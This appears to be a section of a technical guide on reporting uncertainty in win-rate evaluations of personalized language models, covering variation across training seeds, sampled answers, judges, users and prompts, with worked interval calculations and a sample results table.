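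## Reporting the mean and the variance across seeds, users and prompts

A win rate is an average from one test, and running the test again would give a somewhat different figure, even if users themselves gave the verdicts. Error bars show how much the figure would vary, but they cover only the variation from what the evaluator repeated. Papers on personalization often don't make clear what that was.

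### What can vary

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Train the model again with a new seed and rerun the test | Training data, users, prompts |
| Sampled answer | Generate new answers from the same trained model | Trained model, users, prompts |
| Judge run | Give the judge the same two answers again | Everything except the verdict |
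| Prompt | Test each user on more prompts | Trained model, users |
| User | Test more users | Trained model |

A training seed usually controls the order of the training data and the starting values of any new parts of the model. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, the seed set the data order and the starting weights of one small added layer, while the pretrained weights stayed fixed. A sampling seed affects only the choice of words when a trained model generates an answer, so generating 20 sets of answers from one trained model gives no information about how a second training run would turn out. A paper that reports "five seeds" needs to state whether they are training seeds or sampling seeds.

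Judging models can also give different verdicts when they judge the same answers again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 50 pairs of answers ten times each, at the temperature setting meant to remove randomness. Verdicts differed between runs 6.4% of the time, and all the changes came from ten pairs. The overall winner was the same in every run. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a test of four judges in which 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed.

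At a rate of 6.4%, rerunning the judge on 500 comparisons would typically move the win rate by less than one percentage point, so extra judge runs are rarely the best use of a budget. They also measure only chance variation, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes from position bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and disagreement between judges. None of these shows up when the same judge repeats the same task.

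### An example with five training seeds

Suppose an evaluator trains a personalized model five times and tests each version on the same users and prompts. The win rates are 58%, 63%, 55%, 66% and 60%, with a mean of 60.4%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 73.2, so:

standard deviation = √(73.2 / 4) = 4.3 points

standard error = 4.3 / √5 = 1.9 points

95% interval = 60.4 ± 2.78 × 1.9 = 55.1% to 65.7%

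The standard deviation measures how much individual training runs differ. The standard error measures how precisely these five runs estimate the average, and only it shrinks as the evaluator adds runs. The standard deviation is more useful to a reader who plans to train the model once, while the standard error is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the method works on average. A result printed as "60.4 ± 4.3" is of little use unless the paper states whether 4.3 is the standard deviation or the standard error.

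The multiplier of 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 12.3 points.

This interval covers only the variation from retraining, with the same users and prompts. If the 50 people in the test happened to have tastes that were easy to learn, all five scores would be too high, and the spread between them would not show this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Rerunning the same set of questions does not reveal the noise from having picked that set, however many seeds are used.

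Some of the spread comes from sampling, because each retrained model also writes new answers. With few comparisons, this alone can move the win rate by several points. To separate this effect from that of training, the evaluator can sample several sets of answers from one trained model. If the win rates for those sets have a standard deviation of 3 points, training contributes a standard deviation of about √(4.3² − 3²), or 3 points.

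### Why more seeds don't replace more users

With U users, P different prompts for each user and S training seeds, an approximate formula for the variance of the average win rate is

variance ≈ V(user)/U + V(prompt)/(U × P) + V(seed)/S + V(answer)/(U × P × S)

Each V is the variance from one source, except that V(answer) includes the variance from both sampling the answer and running the judge. Taking the square root gives the standard error. The number of seeds S doesn't appear in the user and prompt terms, so retraining with more seeds doesn't reduce them. V(seed) has its own term because a training seed affects every answer. As Wang points out, calculations that assume independent noise on each question work for sampling seeds but not for training seeds.

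The next table uses invented but plausible standard deviations: 15 points between users, 25 between prompts, 4 between training seeds, and 39 for the sampled answer and verdict. Each user answers four prompts.

| Users | Training seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 7.4 points |
| 20 | 5 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.8 points |

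With 20 users, even unlimited retraining leaves a margin of error of almost nine points either way. With 100 users and one seed, most of the uncertainty comes from training, and adding a second and third run removes much of it.

The formula leaves out interactions, such as a training run that works well for some users but not others. It also assumes that each user has their own prompts. If all users share the same prompts, as in the Personalized Soups test with its 50 instructions, the prompt term becomes V(prompt)/P, and adding users no longer reduces it.

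### How much seeds matter in published work

Recent studies of preference fine-tuning report different amounts of seed variation. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, scores from three training seeds had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the gains were about four points or more. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates for two methods, each trained with three seeds. The new method, GAPO, averaged 38.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an existing method, SimPO, averaged 33.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

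*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, found a much larger effect on one type of question. Two runs of the preference-tuning method KTO scored 35.0% and 41.5% on 200 questions about sequences of four events, a difference of 13 answers. The two runs scored the same on sequences of six events, and 47.8% and 50.3% on the whole test. An overall win rate could hide similar variation if one training run did well for users who like brief answers and another for users who like long ones. Evaluators who report results for groups of users should therefore also report the seed variation for each group.

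*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made a measure of models' political preferences less sensitive to the seed. But *MARO* (2026) cites a finding by Hochlehnert and colleagues that reported improvements on small benchmarks could fall within run-to-run variation.

None of these studies trained a model for individual users. A model that learns someone's taste from a few choices could vary more, because each choice has more influence on it, so evaluators can't safely reuse a standard deviation from another paper and have to measure their own.

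### What 46 out of 76 can support

In the 2024 PRISM test, P-DPO with a separate representation for each user scored 60.5% against the chosen responses, or 46 of 76 comparisons. Li and colleagues give no interval for it. The simplest approximation treats the 76 comparisons as independent:

standard error = √(0.605 × 0.395 / 76) = 5.6 points

95% interval = 60.5 ± 1.96 × 5.6 = 49.5% to 71.5%

The interval just includes 50%, and it is probably too narrow, because the comparisons came from only 20 users and verdicts on the same user's conversations are likely to resemble one another. If their correlation is ρ and each user contributes m comparisons, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 3.8 and ρ = 0.2, the interval widens to roughly 47–74%.

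The other reason is that counting ties as wins for both sides inflated the score by an unknown amount. A wider interval doesn't correct this, because the whole interval is too high. The result is compatible with P-DPO being clearly better than the chosen responses, equal to them or somewhat worse. It also comes from one trained model, so it can't show what another run of P-DPO would score.

### Comparisons or users?

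An average over all comparisons gives the most weight to the users who supply the most comparisons. For example, a test might have 76 comparisons from ten users. One user supplies 40, and the candidate wins 32 of them. The other nine users supply four each, and the candidate wins two of each user's four.

- **Per comparison**, the win rate is 50/76, or 66%.
- **Averaged over users**, it is (80% + 9 × 50%) / 10, or 53%.
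- **By majority**, the candidate leads for one user and is level for the other nine.

All three figures are correct. The first suits a company that cares about the average request. The second suits most claims about personalization, because it measures how well the method works for the average person. Li and colleagues count majorities for their per-user rate, which discards the size of each user's preference. They had only 20 users, so their 70% rate against the chosen responses has a 95% interval of about 48–85%.

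*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) shows how much results can differ between users. The method infers a description of an author's style from a few texts and puts it in a model's prompt. It was compared with DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate model for each author. For each test prompt, a judge compared one HyPerAlign answer with ten DITTO answers, and the evaluation used four seeds.

One of the HyPerAlign datasets has emails and blog posts by ten authors, with two or three test prompts per author. When Mistral 7B wrote the HyPerAlign answers, the average win rate was 67%, but the rate for individual authors ranged from 1.7% to 100%.

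The published percentages imply 1,000 verdicts. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way. But the ten authors' win rates have a standard deviation of 31 points, which gives a standard error of 9.7 points and a 95% interval of about 45–89%. Using ten opposing samples and four seeds makes the estimate for each author more precise, but it doesn't add any authors. It probably doesn't capture variation from retraining either, since Gârbacea and Tan describe fine-tuning one DITTO model per author.

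Neither interval accounts for the choice of judging prompt. Normally the judge received the same description of the author's style that HyPerAlign had used to write its answers. When it received the author's own texts instead, the average win rate for Mistral fell from 67% to 58% on the emails and blog posts, and from 67% to 16% on a set of news articles. This effect matters more than any of the error bars, and detecting it requires a second set of verdicts.

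### What published ± figures refer to

In the Personalized Soups test, Li and colleagues report a win rate of 88.9 ± 5.7% against the original model, where 5.7 is the standard error across the six simulated users, not across seeds. Their calculation divides by six, but the usual formula for a sample divides by five and would give 6.2. A t-interval based on 6.2 runs from 73% to 105%. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so an interval that assumes normality is unsuitable here. The bigger problem is that the experimenters chose the six users as three pairs of opposites instead of sampling people at random, so no standard error across them can predict the result for a seventh user. The paper also prints all six win rates, which is more informative.

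In APM, Spohn and colleagues report each ± as a standard deviation across ten random mappings between writing traits and preferred styles. Their best method, routing, had 1.79 ± 0.19 wins per loss on the larger model. The standard error is 0.19/√10, or 0.06, so a 95% interval for the average runs from about 1.65 to 1.93, equivalent to win rates of 62–66%. Repeating the test over mappings is right for this benchmark because its guarantee of fairness holds on average over them. The router must also learn each mapping from scratch, so the spread includes some variation from training, but it doesn't measure variation among real users.

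### Resampling whole users

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly building imitation test sets from the real one. Fiedler recommends resampling the unit that matches the design of the evaluation. For personalized answers, that unit is usually the user:

1. Draw as many users as the test had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the comparisons of each user drawn.
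3. Calculate the win rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The evaluator should resample users, because resampling single comparisons would treat four verdicts from one person as if they came from four people. When all users share the same prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts as well.

A formula can replace the simulation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reproduce the standard error for grouped data, which simplifies to

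standard error = √(sum over users of (wins − comparisons × overall win rate)²) / total comparisons

For the test with one enthusiast, this gives 7.9 points, while treating the 76 comparisons as independent gives 5.4.

Both methods need a fair number of users. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small test sets for which they knew the true score. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For grouped data, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was reliable at every size they tried. With 10 or 20 users, a t-interval from the users' average win rates is a simpler choice, as long as the averages aren't bunched near 0% or 100%.

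For independent comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. For 46 of 76, it gives 49.3–70.8%, almost the same as the simple approximation. The two differ much more when the win rate is near 0% or 100%. If a candidate wins all 50 of its comparisons, the simple approximation gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

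Repeated judgments of the same material cause the same problem as repeated judgments from the same user. Itzhak and colleagues used a binomial test to mark win rates that differed significantly from 50%. They marked a 54% win rate with 4% ties, for the larger of two Qwen models and the imaginary advanced developer. The test material was 100 coding problems, each rewritten twice, and 200 comparisons would be too few to make that result significant. The test therefore seems to have counted each judge's verdict separately, although two judges' verdicts on the same answers are far from independent.

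### Comparing two candidates on the same prompts

When two candidates are judged against the same comparator on the same prompts, the evaluator should subtract their results prompt by prompt and calculate the interval for the differences. A difficult prompt or an undemanding user tends to affect both candidates similarly, and subtracting removes much of that shared effect.

Against the 76 chosen responses, P-DPO won or tied 46 times and ordinary DPO 32 times, a difference of 18 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a margin of error of 16 points either way. Now suppose that P-DPO alone succeeded on b = 20 prompts and ordinary DPO alone on c = 6, while the other 50 had the same result for both. The paired standard error is

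√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 − 14²/76) / 76 = 6.4 points

and the margin falls to 12 points. Li and colleagues don't report how often the two models succeeded on the same prompts, so the true margin is unknown. It would be wider than 16 points if they had mostly succeeded on different ones. Publishing the verdict on each prompt would let readers check, and would also let them group the verdicts by user.

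Pairing helps more when several answers are sampled per prompt. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from questions with right answers, and Wang notes that other kinds of evaluation still need testing. Preferences, unlike correctness, differ between users, so sampling more answers may help less.

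Training runs can be paired too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to explain its own internal states and measured the gain from DPO separately within each of five seeds. On one measure, the gain averaged 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010. In a personalized evaluation, the candidate and the pooled model can likewise share a starting point and a seed.

### Giving both models the same luck

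A language model picks each word partly at random, and two models being compared normally make their random choices independently. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave both models the same random numbers instead. This makes similar models more likely to write similar answers to the same prompt, without changing how either model behaves on its own.

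One study tested six Llama models, three of them compressed versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 questions with ten sampling seeds. GPT-4o judged the answers and could declare ties. Using the same random numbers across models generally lowered the win rates, which counted only outright wins. For one compressed version, it raised ties by 11–24% against the most similar models.

The ranking also changed. With independent random numbers, the original model and this compressed version shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, their averages were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked first.

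A simple case shows why win rates fall. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and model A gives the good one with probability 0.5 and model B with probability 0.4.

| Random numbers | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 50% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% |

With shared numbers, A gives the good answer whenever B does, so B never wins. A's lead over B is 10 points either way.

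Corvelo Benz and colleagues also construct an example with three models and two prompts in which sharing reverses the order of the best and worst models. The reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. With half credit, each score depends only on wins minus losses, which sharing doesn't change in this two-answer setting, so the ranking stays the same. This is another reason to prefer half credit, although the result may not carry over exactly to real answers, which are more varied.

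Sharing random numbers between models suits a comparison of a personalized model with its unpersonalized baseline, because the two usually have the same vocabulary and similar word probabilities. On benchmarks with right answers, sharing cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% for very similar models. The evaluator should say whether the models shared random numbers, and should never mix win rates obtained with and without sharing in one table.

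### Retraining costs and the best seed

Retraining often takes more compute than repeating any other part of the experiment, and not every claim needs it. A company deciding whether to release one trained model can test that model on many users and ignore the training seed. A paper claiming that a training method works needs several training runs, because readers will train their own models. If only one run is feasible, the paper should attribute the result to that trained model rather than to the method.

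An evaluator with a limited budget can repeat training for only the most important comparison, usually the one with pooled training, and use single runs for the rest. If the comparator was also trained, it needs as many runs as the candidate, since its seed could be unlucky too. Three runs are enough to reveal a very unstable method, but they give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

Reporting only the best run overstates the win rate. In the five-seed example, it would give 66% instead of the average of 60.4%. Even for a method with no advantage, whose runs averaged 50% with the same spread, the best of five runs would average about 55%. Keeping the best model is legitimate if the evaluator chooses it on one group of users and reports its win rate on another. The evaluator should also fix the number of seeds in advance and report every run, including failed ones.

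Papers should report seeds used during development separately, because researchers may have tuned the settings until those runs looked good. *Learning Where It Matters* lists its development seed apart from the three seeds in its averages. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO, reports the seeds themselves along with the mean and variance.

### A model results table

The figures below are invented, except those reused from the five-seed example. Each of 50 users supplied eight prompts, which over five training runs gave 2,000 comparisons per column.

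| | Against the unpersonalized model | Against pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties as half a win | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Wins / ties / losses | 1,058 / 300 / 642 | 848 / 400 / 752 |
| Win rate for each training seed | 58, 63, 55, 66, 60% | 51, 54, 50, 55, 52% |
| Standard deviation across training seeds | 4.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard deviation across users' averages | 25 points | 22 points |
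| 95% interval, retraining only | 55–66% | 50–55% |
| 95% interval, retraining and new users | 52–69% | 46–59% |

The last row combines the two standard errors. In the first column, they are 4.3/√5 = 1.9 points for training and 25/√50 = 3.5 points for users. The combined standard error is √(1.9² + 3.5²), or 4.0 points, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side. Because each user brought their own prompts, the standard error for users already includes variation between prompts.

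The sentence that accompanies the table should name the comparator, the judge, the tie rule and everything that the interval covers:

"Over five training runs, the personalized model won 60.4% of comparisons with the same model given no user information, counting ties as half a win. GPT-6.2 Astra judged each pair in both orders. The 95% interval, 52–69%, accounts for variation from retraining and from new users with their own prompts, but not for the judge's errors."
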